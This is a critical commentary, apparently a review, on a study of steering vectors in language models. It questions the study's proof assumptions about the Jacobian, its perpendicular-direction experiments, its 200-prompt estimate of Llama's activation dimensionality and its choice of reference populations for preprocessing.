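The proof assumes that steering is weak enough for the linear approximation to hold and that the rank of J is lower than the number of coordinates. It also assumes that the researcher works at a single layer and has no further constraint, such as sparsity, for choosing among the vectors. Because J varies with the prompt, two vectors are equivalent on every prompt only if the same v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0 for every prompt's J. The proof does not establish that such a v₀ exists.

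The experiments support a weaker conclusion. Venkatesh and Kurapath added random perpendicular directions to steering vectors for five traits, including formality and sentiment, in two models. Classifiers usually detected little change in the trait. But in a related test, perpendicular directions of matched length shifted the next-token scores 54–105% as much as the original steering vector did, so the outputs were not equivalent even if the measured trait was similar.

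They also estimated that Llama's activations vary substantially in only 57–63 of 4,096 directions. This does not measure J, because a model can be sensitive to a direction in which its activations vary little. They acknowledge they did not verify the connection. The estimate also used only 200 prompts, so with one activation per prompt, it could find nonzero variance in at most 199 independent directions.

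Preprocessing with two different reference populations can produce steering vectors for legal text that differ only in how strongly they push away from medical text. If both vectors make the model's responses to everyday prompts sound equally legal, a test on those prompts cannot distinguish them, but a test on medical prompts might.
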